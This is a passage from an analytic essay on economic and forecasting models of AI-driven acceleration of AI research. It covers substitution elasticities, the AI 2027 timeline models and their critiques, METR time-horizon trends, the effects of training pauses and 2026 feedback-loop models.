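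This reply works if researchers can keep learning from models of a fixed ability. It fails if they need experiments on models near the frontier. When a company uses better software to train better models, it also raises the frontier, so its chips can still run only the same number of near-frontier experiments. The company could stop making its models more capable for a while and only reduce the computing power they need. It would then have more and more AI researchers, but they would be no smarter than before.

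Forethought doubts that near-frontier experiments are essential. Over the past decade, training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI computing, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell. If those experiments had been the bottleneck, progress in algorithms should have slowed, but it didn't. This is decent evidence against a σ near zero in the second version of Whitfill and Wu's model. The most likely explanation is that researchers got better at using small experiments to predict the results of large ones. They may not be able to keep doing so with ever smaller experiments. Some improvements help mainly at large scale, and Josephson (2025) argues in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the improvements that help most at that scale also take the most computing to find and validate.

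Artificial researchers could also choose their experiments better, stop unpromising ones early and optimize every part of the software. Forethought thinks that unlimited help of this kind would probably make progress more than 30 times faster, and almost certainly more than 10 times faster. Under the CES function, that implies a σ between 0.83 and 1. But the maximum speedup is a judgment informed by conversations with AI researchers, so the σ calculated from it adds no independent evidence.

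Sceptics have usually taken σ from ordinary industry. One well-known estimate for US manufacturing is about 0.7, which would limit AI progress to between five and six times its current speed. Forethought objects that such estimates come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold, and the first row of the CES table shows how little such data reveal about extreme ratios. The estimates also count workers without allowing for smarter ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. These are fair reasons to distrust the manufacturing estimate, but only the eight guesses are evidence that the right figure is higher.

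σ may also rise with time. Studies over longer periods tend to find higher values, and the economist Charles Jones has suggested that this is because people gradually invent methods that suit the new mix of inputs. A laboratory that suddenly has a million artificial researchers might get little from them at first and much more once it has reorganized its research around them. Forethought expects fast-thinking AI systems to manage this in days or weeks. That could be optimistic, since working out how to do research with fewer experiments may itself take experiments.

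After weighing all this, Forethought gives a 10 to 40% chance that software alone could multiply effective training compute by 100,000 within a year. The range is wide because little of the argument uses data from AI research. Besides randomized computing budgets, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computing, or both. With equal weights on staff and computing, doubling the staff would increase progress by 33% at σ = 0.5 and 46% at σ = 2, and managers' guesses may well be too rough to tell these apart. Their other suggestion, to run the experiments with AI labour instead of human labour, looks more promising because a team can get a hundred times as much AI labour without hiring anyone.

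### The marginal returns to intelligence

So far, thinking has been a single input. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, instead divides research into many tasks, as he did in earlier work on weak links with Aghion and Charles Jones. Machines do some of the tasks and people do the others, and a CES function combines the results. He uses this model to study what Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has called the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much faster research gets when the machines doing part of it get smarter.

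When machines improve slightly, research speeds up by the size of the improvement times the share of research spending that goes to machines. Benjamin Jones puts this share at about a third for research in general, so machines that are 1% better at their tasks speed up progress by about 0.33%. Larger improvements bring diminishing returns because the other tasks limit the overall pace. In most of his examples, Jones sets σ to 0.5, which makes his bottleneck parameter θ equal to −1. Infinitely good machines would then make research only 2.25 times as fast. If AI does only half of the machine tasks, and equipment such as microscopes and particle accelerators does the rest, the limit is 1.44 times.

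Machines help far more by taking over more tasks than by getting better at the ones they already do. This table gives the limits for infinitely capable machines that also take over some of the tasks people do now.

| Share of human tasks that machines take over | Maximum speed-up |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25 |
| 25% | 4 |
| 50% | 9 |
| 90% | 225 |

A tenfold speed-up is therefore impossible until machines can do a little over half of the human tasks, however productive they are. If they can do 80% of those tasks, they need to be only about ten times as productive as today's machines. These are initial speed-ups for a fixed research budget, and they fade if ideas get harder to find.

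The main evidence for a σ of 0.5 is a 2019 study by Benjamin Jones and Mohammad Ahmadpoor. They examined how team members' abilities combine in hundreds of scientific and technological fields, and found that σ was below 1 in all of them and about 0.5 in the typical field. But the study measures how well one person substitutes for another, which may differ from how well thinking substitutes for experiments. Jones also points to large past speedups in single tasks. A computer takes a minute to do a statistical calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics hasn't advanced at anything like that rate.

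He expects the limits to vary by field. In pure mathematics or software design, where nearly every task is thinking, a superintelligent machine could speed up progress enormously, while in drug development or particle physics it might not. AI research produces software, but its budget looks more like an experimental science's. Suppose experiments take two-thirds of the spending, as in Ho and Whitfill's estimate, and AI does everything else infinitely well and for free. With σ at 0.5, progress becomes 2.25 times as fast if the company spends the money it saves on more chips, and only 1.5 times as fast if it can't get more.

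METR's estimate for Anthropic gives some reason to doubt a limit as low as 1.5. If AI caused 80% of a doubling in pace, it alone made progress about 1.8 times as fast, which is already above that limit even though people still closely supervise most of the research. METR's range starts at 1.3, so the estimate may not conflict with the limit, but the central estimate fits better with a σ above 0.5 or with experiments that need less computing power as software improves.

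## Dated forecasts built on accelerating curves: AI 2027 and its critics

Getting a date from a growth equation requires choosing a starting level, a pace and a threshold as well as an exponent. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, made these choices for AI 2027, a month-by-month scenario published in April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Its dates rest on two models. One estimates when AI will be able to do all the coding at a leading AI company, and the other estimates how fast AI will progress after that.

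### From a trend to a date

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimates when the first "superhuman coder" will arrive. This is an AI system that does the coding in AI research 30 times as fast as an AI company's best engineer, and cheaply enough for the company to run 30 copies for every human research engineer.

AI 2027's simpler method extends METR's time-horizon trend. It uses the length of task that an AI completes 80% of the time, instead of half the time. That length was 15 minutes for the best model in March 2025, and the method estimates that it doubles every 4.5 months. METR's estimate of the doubling time was about 7 months for the whole period since 2019 and 3.5 months since the start of 2024, though the second estimate came from few models.

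Lifland gave a 45% chance that the doubling time would stay constant, a 45% chance that each doubling would take 10% less time than the last, and a 10% chance that each would take 10% more. With H for the horizon, the accelerating case is the growth equation dH/dt = kH^p with p at about 1.15. Its doublings add up to

4.5 + 4.05 + 3.65 + … = 4.5/(1 − 0.9) = 45 months

so the horizon becomes infinite in December 2028. The total is ten times the first doubling, and the starting horizon doesn't appear in it.

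The horizon required for a superhuman coder also hardly affects the forecast date. Jurkovic's central estimate was 1.5 months of working time, and Lifland's was 10 years, with a range that went up to 1,200 years. The table shows when the horizon alone would reach each of these.

| Horizon needed | Doublings from 15 minutes | Each 10% shorter | All the same | Each 10% longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
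| 1.5 months | 10 | Aug 2027 | Dec 2028 | Feb 2031 |
| 10 years | 16 | Apr 2028 | Apr 2031 | Mar 2039 |
| 1,200 years | 23 | Aug 2028 | Nov 2033 | Aug 2055 |
| Infinite | No limit | Dec 2028 | Never | Never |

Raising the target horizon from 1.5 months to 1,200 years delays the date it is reached by one year on the accelerating curve and by five on the exponential. Choosing the accelerating curve therefore fixes a latest date for reaching the target before anyone decides what a superhuman coder has to be able to do. That date depends only on how long the first doubling takes and how much shorter each later doubling is. If the first doubling takes 9 months, the top of Lifland and Jurkovic's range, the horizon becomes infinite in September 2032. If the first doubling is left unchanged but each later one is 5% shorter instead of 10%, the date is also September 2032, and at 15% it is September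 2027.

The full model adds about four months for making the system fast and cheap enough, and subtracts about one month because companies have better models than they release. It also assumes that progress speeds up as AI begins to help with research. Lifland's median is August 2027. Without the speed-up from AI help, even the accelerating curve doesn't reach his ten-year horizon until April 2028, so that assumption must account for a good part of the result.

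Lifland puts more weight on the other method, which starts from the date when AI will match the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and then adds the time needed to close the remaining gaps. These include handling large codebases and working without automatic feedback. His central estimates total about 42 months at the 2024 pace of progress. The largest, 18 months, is again for longer time horizons, and he calculated it from the same three curves.

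Neither Lifland nor Jurkovic simply adopted the models' dates. After allowing for other factors, Lifland's median was 2030 and Jurkovic's was 2028.

### Nineteen years in four months

The scenario's other model, AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, is based on research time rather than time horizons. For each stage of AI ability, it estimates how long human researchers would need to reach the next stage on their own, then divides that time by a progress multiplier, which is how many times faster research goes with the AI systems of that stage.

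| Step | Human-only time (80% interval) | Multiplier, start to end | Time with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| From AI that matches the best researchers to AI vastly better than them | 19 years (2.3 to 380) | 25 to 250 | 3.6 months |
| From there to AI far better than people at everything | 95 years (2.4 to 1,000,000) | 250 to 2,000 | 1.9 months |

The last column shows what the central values give if the multiplier rises by the same percentage with each year's worth of progress. The forecast's own median dates are July 2027 for the start of the first step, November 2027 for the end of that step, and April 2028 for the end of the second.

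This is the trade-off between λ and β in another form. The second step takes five times as much human work as the first, but research is about ten times as fast by then, so the step takes half as long. All of these figures are judgments with wide uncertainty intervals. If the second step needs a million years of human work, it takes at least 500 years even with research going 2,000 times as fast.

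### titotal's critique

The most detailed criticism is *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), by a computational physicist who writes as titotal. It examines the timelines model and its code, which is only about 300 lines long.

titotal's main target was the accelerating curve, for which he found no good justification. Lifland and Jurkovic had given two reasons for it. METR's recent trend was faster than its long-run trend, and people seem to find the step from one-month to two-month tasks smaller than the step from one day to two. AI Futures Project has also argued that an AI better than people at tasks of every length must have an infinite horizon, to which a reader replied that it only has to exceed what a person can do in a lifetime. These are reasons to take some acceleration seriously. None of them favours 10% over 5% or 15%, or implies that the percentage stays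 the same for dozens of doublings.

He also complained that the curves fitted the past data poorly. Extended back six years from March 2025, the 10% curve gives nine doublings, which is close to METR's record for the 80% horizon. The version with a constant doubling time of 4.5 months gives 16, which is far too many. But an exponential that doubles every 7.5 months fits those six years just as well as the 10% curve, so the data can't show which of the two is right. The exponential reaches a ten-year horizon in 2035, while the 10% curve reaches it in 2028.

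Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Analyzing a Critique of the AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, thought titotal sometimes demanded too close a match with the past. That objection is reasonable for a forecast that openly relies on judgment, but it doesn't help us choose between two curves that match the past equally well and disagree by seven years.

Another objection was that the model barely responds to its starting value. Suppose the best AI of March 2025 had managed tasks of 15 milliseconds instead of 15 minutes. The exponential would then reach a ten-year horizon six years later, but the accelerating curve would reach it less than seven months later. Lifland replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon that far should also lower the probability of acceleration, because the arguments for it are stronger at long horizons. His reply fairly describes what he believes, but it also means that the percentage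 by which each doubling time shrinks can't be constant across all horizons, although the curve uses the same percentage throughout.

Some inputs that Lifland and Jurkovic described at length had little effect. They fitted an S-shaped curve to past RE-Bench scores and got a date in 2026 for AI matching the best humans. Changing the curve's highest possible score within the range they tried moved that date by only about half a year. The forecasts then used ranges chosen by judgment, and Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031.

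titotal also objected that a widely shared graph of the accelerating curve didn't match the model. In tdo's 2025 forum thread *tdko's Shortform*, a commenter read the graph as showing an 80% horizon of 4 hours at the end of 2025. The central values in the model's own table give about one hour, before any speed-up from AI. The mismatch led readers astray when OpenAI's GPT-5 came out in August 2025 with an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. The commenter took this as strong evidence against the accelerating model. It was far below the graph, but the curve in the table gives 33 minutes for that month, so it was only a mild disappointment for the model.

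### What the forecasters changed

Lifland had already revised the model in May 2025, after comments from another reader, which moved the time-horizon method's median from August 2027 to February 2029. The largest change, modeling diminishing returns to research properly, added 13 months. Letting the chance of acceleration rise gradually with the horizon added another five. titotal thought most of his objections still applied.

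In December 2025 Lifland and Jurkovic added a note about a bug in how the code calculated the speed-up from AI. If AI makes research 1.1 times as fast at the start and 8.5 times as fast at the end, the speed-up halfway was meant to be 1.87. The code gave 3.06, which made the median forecast about nine months too early.

AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* answers the main criticisms and says that some of them helped shape the group's next model. *The practical value of flawed models* accepts the critique but still holds that such a model could help people make decisions. Its author had set the probability of acceleration to roughly zero when trying out the code. Lifland and Jurkovic's defence was that there isn't enough evidence to forecast advanced AI without intuitive judgment. That seems right, but then readers should be able to see the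 judgment, and in the time-horizon method most of it went into one percentage.

The group replaced both models with a single one, the AI Futures Model (2025), in December 2025. Its first milestone is the "automated coder", the point at which a company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AI. The time horizon now depends on effective compute instead of the calendar date. The model therefore separates how much effective compute each doubling of the horizon takes from how fast effective compute grows as AI takes over research, two things that were easy to confuse in the old curve. The new model put full coding automation three to five years later than the old one, largely because it assumed less help from AI before that point.

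The forecasts then moved earlier. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) cut their estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, also cut the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. His median forecast for the arrival of the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

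By August the group had lost some confidence in the method itself. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) listed its "huge weaknesses" in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They didn't know which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does, and people still disagreed strongly about how much the trend should accelerate. Both issues were among titotal's main subjects fourteen months earlier. The group now prefers to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers' work, which has a clearer endpoint but still requires choosing a curve.

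### What a faster trend shows

Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026 that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models reached up to 27 hours at a 50% success rate. The 50% horizon had been about one hour in March 2025, twenty months earlier. Starting from one hour, a constant doubling time of 4.5 months gives 22 hours after twenty months, and the 10% rule gives 48. The reported 27 hours is closer to the constant-doubling figure, and a constant doubling time of 4.2 months would match it.

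The pace is also slower than the 10% rule predicts, since the doubling time should have dropped to 2.5 months by November. Restarting the rule in November with a doubling time of 3.6 months makes the horizon infinite in November 2029. This is eleven months later than on the original curve, even though that doubling time is shorter than the one Lifland and Jurkovic began with.

Doubling times have clearly shortened since 2019. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) put them at around 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. For comparison, 3.6 months is about 110 days. Anyone who extended the seven-month trend would have been badly wrong. The shortening is some evidence for the accelerating curve.

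These figures are weak evidence for a law, though, because a one-off change in how companies train models could have caused much of the drop in doubling time. *METR Time Horizons* calculated early in 2026 that horizons were growing tenfold a year, and attributed this to companies spending a fast-growing share of their computing on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from trial and error. It predicted slower growth in 2026 or 2027, because that share can't keep growing at the same rate once it is large. Tenfold a year is a doubling every 3.6 months, the same as METR's figure for November. If both estimates are right, growth had neither slowed nor accelerated further, whereas under the 10% rule the doubling time would have fallen to about 2.7 months by November. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the two estimates use different sets of tasks and Kokotajlo and Lifland's figures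 from the spring showed slower growth.

AI's own help with research is another possible cause, and METR's estimate for Anthropic makes it quite plausible. But that would mean research is going faster, whereas the original accelerating curve was about long tasks being easy once an AI can do fairly long ones.

The apparent acceleration could also come from the scale used to measure time horizons. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. As models moved through the 2-to-30-minute range, horizon growth would have appeared to speed up even if the pace of research hadn't changed. The best models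 were past that range by early 2025, so this effect can't explain why the trend has stayed fast since.

METR's estimate of how fast time horizons double is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the forum user ErnestScribbler allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, while systematic errors in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. He couldn't test whether METR timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, a bias that could also change the doubling time.

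A horizon on test tasks may also be a poor guide to performance on ordinary work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared forecasts with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, horizons extrapolated from METR's data were 33 times as long as those OpenAI reported for its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. The AI 2027 curve was more than 110 times as high as either company's figure. Naam's comparison is a serious problem for any forecast that treats a certain horizon on METR's tasks as the point where AI can replace engineers. It matters less for the shape of the trend, unless the gap keeps growing, as he says it did between June and October.

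### A good date and a bad equation

AI 2027's timeline may yet prove accurate. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that AI was progressing at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they raised that estimate to about 75% in July. In November, Lifland and colleagues concluded from METR's report that AI was already speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7, which put the real world five months ahead of the scenario on that measure. They now think AI will probably be able to replace the best human researchers in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down.

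If that happens, the original median of August 2027 will look impressive. But Lifland's own corrections moved the median to 2029, so if the uncorrected version proves accurate, its errors will have happened to offset something else the model left out. The 80% interval also ran from October 2025 to 2039, so a wide range of outcomes would have counted as a success.

The later model had the opposite problem. Less than three months before METR's report, even its most aggressive version gave under a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November. The more carefully built model was further from METR's estimate than the rough scenario it replaced, but that is a poor reason to return to the scenario's equation. Testing an equation requires checking its intermediate predictions, such as the length of the next doubling, and the 10% rule has been less accurate on those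 than on the date it predicted.

### Six weeks or three days

People now use these models to judge policies as well as to set dates. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model until at least January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). The delay is at least six weeks, which a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) calls "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The next day, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gave the AI Futures Project's estimate that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days.

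The growth equation helps explain this small number. Suppose something lowers k by a share x for D days, after which k recovers. Since k appears in the solution only multiplied by time, every later level of A arrives exactly x·D days late. This is true for any p, whether or not the curve is heading for a singularity. If all progress stops for six weeks (42 days), everything after that comes 42 days late. A delay of 2 to 3 days means that progress runs only 5 to 7% slower during the six weeks.

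That percentage follows mostly from Lifland's assumption that research and development continue. Anthropic's researchers and its existing AI systems keep looking for improvements, and the run that starts in January can use whatever they find. The company loses only what the new model would have contributed if it had arrived earlier. A smooth measure of progress such as effective compute suits this assumption well. But if researchers need the new model to find out what to try next, more of their work has to wait. If half of all progress depended on the run, the delay would be three weeks. Lifland thinks his estimate is slightly too low.

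A repeated delay has a much larger effect. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for capabilities research, as an experiment. Lifland estimates that doing this throughout takeoff would postpone fully automated AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the same takeoff model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. The effect is limited because research continues during each wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one.

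These results agree fairly well, but they come from one forecasting model, so they don't confirm each other. That model had also just missed a 1.7-fold acceleration, and its forecasts have moved by years within a single year. The difference between two runs can be more reliable than either date, because many errors affect both runs equally. But an error in how much research depends on having the newest AI model doesn't cancel, because the comparison measures that dependence.

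## The models of 2026: partial automation and several feedback loops

People did all the research in Bloom and colleagues' data, while AI does all of it from the first day in Davidson and Houlden's simulation. AI companies in 2026 are between the two, with AI doing a growing share of the work. Four models published between April and October 2026 try to account for this, either by having AI do only some of the research or by adding feedback loops outside software.

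### How much faster do researchers work?

Any such model needs an estimate of how much more research gets done when AI improves, and the evidence on this is poor. The largest figure comes from Anthropic, which says its engineers ship about eight times as much code per quarter as they did before 2025 (Fortune, 2026). But nobody knows how to convert lines of code into research progress.

Survey estimates are smaller. Anthropic surveyed its staff about Claude Mythos Preview, a model it announced in April 2026, and they estimated that AI made them about four times as productive. In May, METR published a survey of 349 technical workers, whose median estimates were between 1.4 and 2 times. Both surveys came with strong warnings against taking the answers literally. Only 4 of 18 respondents in Anthropic's survey thought Mythos Preview could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of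 work on the tools around it.

The best-known experiment, however, found that AI slowed developers down. In early 2025, METR had 16 experienced open-source developers list 246 tasks from their own projects, and randomly chose whether they could use AI on each one. The AI tools they used are now long out of date, and a follow-up with 57 developers was inconclusive because, as Tadepalli notes, the developers were selective about which tasks they submitted and reported their time unreliably.

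AI's judgment also seems to be improving. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison in which Mythos Preview made better AI research decisions than people 64% of the time, up from 50% for Anthropic's 2025 models. The comparison doesn't measure how much faster research goes as a result.

### Following a 1% gain around the loop

Cunningham and colleagues make the most direct attempt to calculate how strong the loop is today. Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more effort finds better algorithms. An improvement passes through each step in turn, so the strength of the loop is the product of the three steps' elasticities. Acceleration is self-sustaining if the product is above 1.

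They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts the results of many tests on a single scale. Each doubling of training computation adds about 4.5 points, and they assume that a doubling of algorithmic efficiency adds the same. A 1% gain in efficiency is then worth 0.065 points. With r at 1, their own rough estimate, those 0.065 points have to bring 1% more research effort for the gain to reproduce itself, so each full point has to bring

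1/6.5 = 0.15

or about 15% more. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

To see whether AI comes close to this, they compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scores 16 points less. Nobody had shown convincingly that AI sped up engineers at that time. If AI now makes research four times as productive, the gain per point is

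ln 4/16 = 0.087

or about 9%. The strength of the loop is 0.087 × 6.5, or 0.56, so a 1% gain in efficiency eventually leads to a further 0.56%. In the growth equation, that makes p equal to 1 − 0.44β, which is below 1 for any positive β. To reach the threshold over those 16 points, AI would have had to make research about 12 times as productive.

Even so, with a loop of 0.56, steady growth in staff and computers makes software improve about 2.3 times as fast in the long run as it would without the loop, because 1 + 0.56 + 0.56² + … adds up to about 2.3.

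The verdict depends heavily on the inputs, as this table shows. It changes one of them at a time.

| Input | Gain per point | Gain needed | Strength of loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 9% | 15% | 0.56 |
| Research twice as productive, not four times | 4% | 15% | 0.28 |
| Fourfold gain applies only to human work, a third of the total | 3% | 15% | 0.19 |
| Gain per point rose steadily from zero | 17% now | 15% | 1.13 |
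| Efficiency grows tenfold a year, not threefold | 9% | 7% | 1.18 |

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They also point out that it describes only people's own work. If this work is a third of the research input and σ is 1, making it four times as productive raises total research effort only 1.6-fold.

Today's value could also be much higher than their average. AI was of little use to researchers at the start of the period and is of considerable use now, so the latest points probably brought more than the first ones did. If the value rose steadily from zero, an average of 9% would put the current figure at 17%, just above the threshold. The authors make the same point less formally, and so don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

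The assumption that r is 1 matters as much. Any r above about 1.8 would reverse the conclusion, and the highest estimate of efficiency growth implies an r of 2.1. But that estimate probably counts some of AI's own research as people's. The data also come from two different models, since the fourfold figure is for Mythos Preview and the 16 points are for Opus 4.8. This would change the conclusion only if Mythos Preview were no more than nine points above 3.7 Sonnet.

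The paper also describes a calculation that needs no survey. Older research on the trade-off between better models and more copies suggests that one index point is worth about as much as running 15 to 30% more copies. Multiplying this by AI's share of research spending gives the effect on research. Even at the top of the range, AI labour would have to take up half the research budget for the loop to reach 1. No company publishes that share, and the authors assume it is still low.

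The loop probably wasn't self-sustaining on average between early 2025 and mid-2026, since estimates come close to that threshold only with a generous survey answer or a high r. Its current strength is much less clear.

### Low-hanging apples

The calculation above treats technology as a single number, so a 1% improvement found by an AI is no different from one found by a person. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, drop this assumption. They compare research to an apple tree. People can reach every apple, while robots are cheaper but reach only the low ones. Let m be the share of apples within the robots' reach, and let u and v be the amounts of searching that people and robots have done. The share of apples still on the tree is

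m·e^(−u−v) + (1 − m)·e^(−u)

(In the paper, λ denotes the robots' reach, not the duplication parameter.) The second term stays at the level set by people, however large v gets.

Suppose robots can reach 30% of the apples, people pick about 1% of the remaining apples for every $1,000, and searching costs a tenth as much with robots.

| Spending | Apples picked by people alone | Apples picked by robots alone |
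|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 5% | 12% |
| $10,000 | 10% | 19% |
| $34,000 | 29% | 29% |
| $50,000 | 39% | 30% |
| $100,000 | 63% | 30% |

The best plan is to spend the first $13,500 on robots and everything after that on people. Once people take over, they pick the same proportion of the remaining apples per dollar as before. The robots cause a jump in progress but don't permanently speed it up. Sending them out a second time achieves almost nothing, so an agent that does as well as a person over one week can't match two weeks of the person's work by running twice.

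A public competition to train a small language model, NanoGPT, as quickly as possible provides some support for this picture. People contributed Muon, a new training method that cut the time by 21% and that many companies now use. AI systems' contributions included replacing a slow piece of code with a faster library call, which saved about 1.2%. In a similar project, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent try about 700 changes over two days. About 20 helped, and together they made training 11% faster, but he didn't consider them groundbreaking research.

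METR's *Expenditure Horizon* (2026) measures where the two curves cross. The researchers estimated from interviews with two frequent contributors that people need about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500, for each further 1% improvement in NanoGPT. They then gave AI agents the record from March 2026 and let them spend more than $10,000 improving it. The best agents were as cost-effective as people up to a budget of about $3,000, which buys little more than a 1% improvement. After that, their progress levelled off.

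This competition should suit AI agents, because a training run takes less than two minutes and anyone can check the result. The agents' limited progress here is therefore fairly strong evidence that agents working alone weren't transforming this kind of research by July. But this result doesn't cover people working with AI, and experiments made up 70 to 90% of the cost in most runs, partly because the setup was wasteful. METR also found that GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 had clearly made progress, while the older GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 had made no real progress. Stronger models have come out since.

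Apple-picking could turn into an explosion if the apples a robot picks make the next robot taller. Progress then sustains itself if there are enough apples just above the current reach and each one adds enough height. The gains keep growing if every 10 centimetres of extra reach leads to another 12, but they shrink if the robots come to a part of the tree where it leads to only 8. Cunningham and Shetty call this dynamic version a proof of concept, and nobody knows how many easy improvements are left in AI research.

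Cunningham and colleagues describe another way for a spurt to end. Suppose training has two parts that each use half of the computation, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduces that part's computation to zero, training as a whole becomes only twice as efficient. The strength of the feedback loop could be above 1 at the start of such a spurt and close to zero by the end.

Cunningham and Shetty expect overall progress to look smooth despite jumps like these, because companies release new models often, human discoveries give agents new things to optimize, and AI helps people with their own work.

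### More tasks, or more work per chip

Tadepalli's related complaint is that Jones's equation counts research in interchangeable units. This implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. By the same logic, enough copies of a weak AI could replace a strong one. He therefore separates progress in capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from progress in efficiency, the amount of work it does on those tasks per unit of computing power. Benjamin Jones made a similar distinction in 2025, and Tadepalli puts it into a feedback loop.

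Each kind of progress raises a different limit on research. Let L be the human staff, X the labour that the company's computers can supply, and a the share of tasks that AI can do. People have to do the rest, and since the tasks are poor substitutes for one another, total research can't exceed

L/(1 − a)^(1/(1−σ))

It also can't exceed L + X, the total amount of labour. With his σ of 0.61, AI that can do 90% of tasks raises the first limit to about 370 times what the staff would manage alone. But if the computers supply only as much labour as the staff, the second limit is twice what the staff would manage alone. AI that could do 99% of tasks wouldn't help, because the company would spread the same computing power over more of them. If X grows without limit while a stays at 90%, research levels off at the first limit.

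A software intelligence explosion therefore requires both limits to rise faster than ideas get harder to find. Tadepalli calculates a return for each limit, defined in the same way as r. Both returns must be above 1, so the lower one determines whether an explosion can occur.

He estimates that AI gets about 2.5 times as efficient at a fixed task each year, while research staff grows about 2.4-fold. Dividing the logarithms of these two growth factors gives an efficiency return of 0.92/0.86, or 1.07.

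No one has a complete list of AI research tasks, so he estimates the capability return from time horizons.

1. METR's horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023, which is 6.9-fold a year.
2. Software accounts for 46% of that growth on a log scale, or 2.4-fold a year. The rest comes from more training computation, which stays fixed in this kind of explosion.
3. Judging by how long METR's tasks take people, each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before.
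4. Putting this into the formula for the first limit and dividing by staff growth gives a return of 3.45.

The third step is the weakest. It relies on 15 tasks longer than four hours, and no measured human completion time in the sample exceeds 18.5 hours. Public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours, so the calculation already extends beyond its data. If the fit uses tasks longer than one hour instead, each doubling automates only 30% of the remaining work. But the return would still be about 1.4, so efficiency would still be the tighter constraint.

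To allow for uncertainty, Tadepalli drew all six inputs at random 200,000 times. The efficiency return was above 1 in 56% of draws, the capability return in 85%, and both in 49%. The 49% is the share of draws from ranges that he chose to cover the published estimates. He warns that it isn't the probability of an explosion, and he doesn't think data this noisy can support a precise probability.

His more robust result is that efficiency progress is the most useful input to measure. Learning its true rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in the model, while learning all the other inputs together would remove 24%. None of the draws in the slowest fifth of efficiency progress produced an explosion, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth did.

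The 1.07 is fragile. The efficiency figure averages four estimates, including the 9% a year that doesn't depend on the scale of training. Leaving that estimate out raises the efficiency return to 1.26, and the share of draws with a return above 1 rises from 56% to about 70%. The model also leaves out experiments. If the growth in computing for experiments counts as research input, the return falls to 0.80. The capability return makes little difference to either result, and the recent speed-up in time horizons would only raise that return further.

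Tadepalli suggests that a government wanting to prevent an explosion should target efficiency, because in his central case a 6% cut in the efficiency return would be enough. That follows from the model, but his 95% interval for the return runs from 0.45 to 2.52, so a regulator could not know whether a 6% cut was far too small or unnecessary.

### Loops through chips and revenue

AI can improve hardware as well as software. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model a network in which research in one sector makes research in others more productive. For example, better software helps engineers design chips, and better chips run more software research. The model also includes an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth is explosive if these loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding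 ideas.

With several technologies, one exponent p is no longer enough. What takes its place is a table of elasticities, such as this made-up one:

| | 1% better software | 1% better chips |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of software progress rises by | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Pace of chip progress rises by | 0.3% | 0.8% |

On its own, each technology has a p of 0.8, so its growth rate falls. But if both improve by 1%, the pace of each rises by 1.1%, so together they behave like a single technology with p = 1.1. This 1.1 is the dominant eigenvalue of the table. In general, one mix of improvements raises every technology's pace by the same multiple of that technology's own improvement, and the dominant eigenvalue is that multiple. Growth accelerates by itself if the dominant eigenvalue is above 1.

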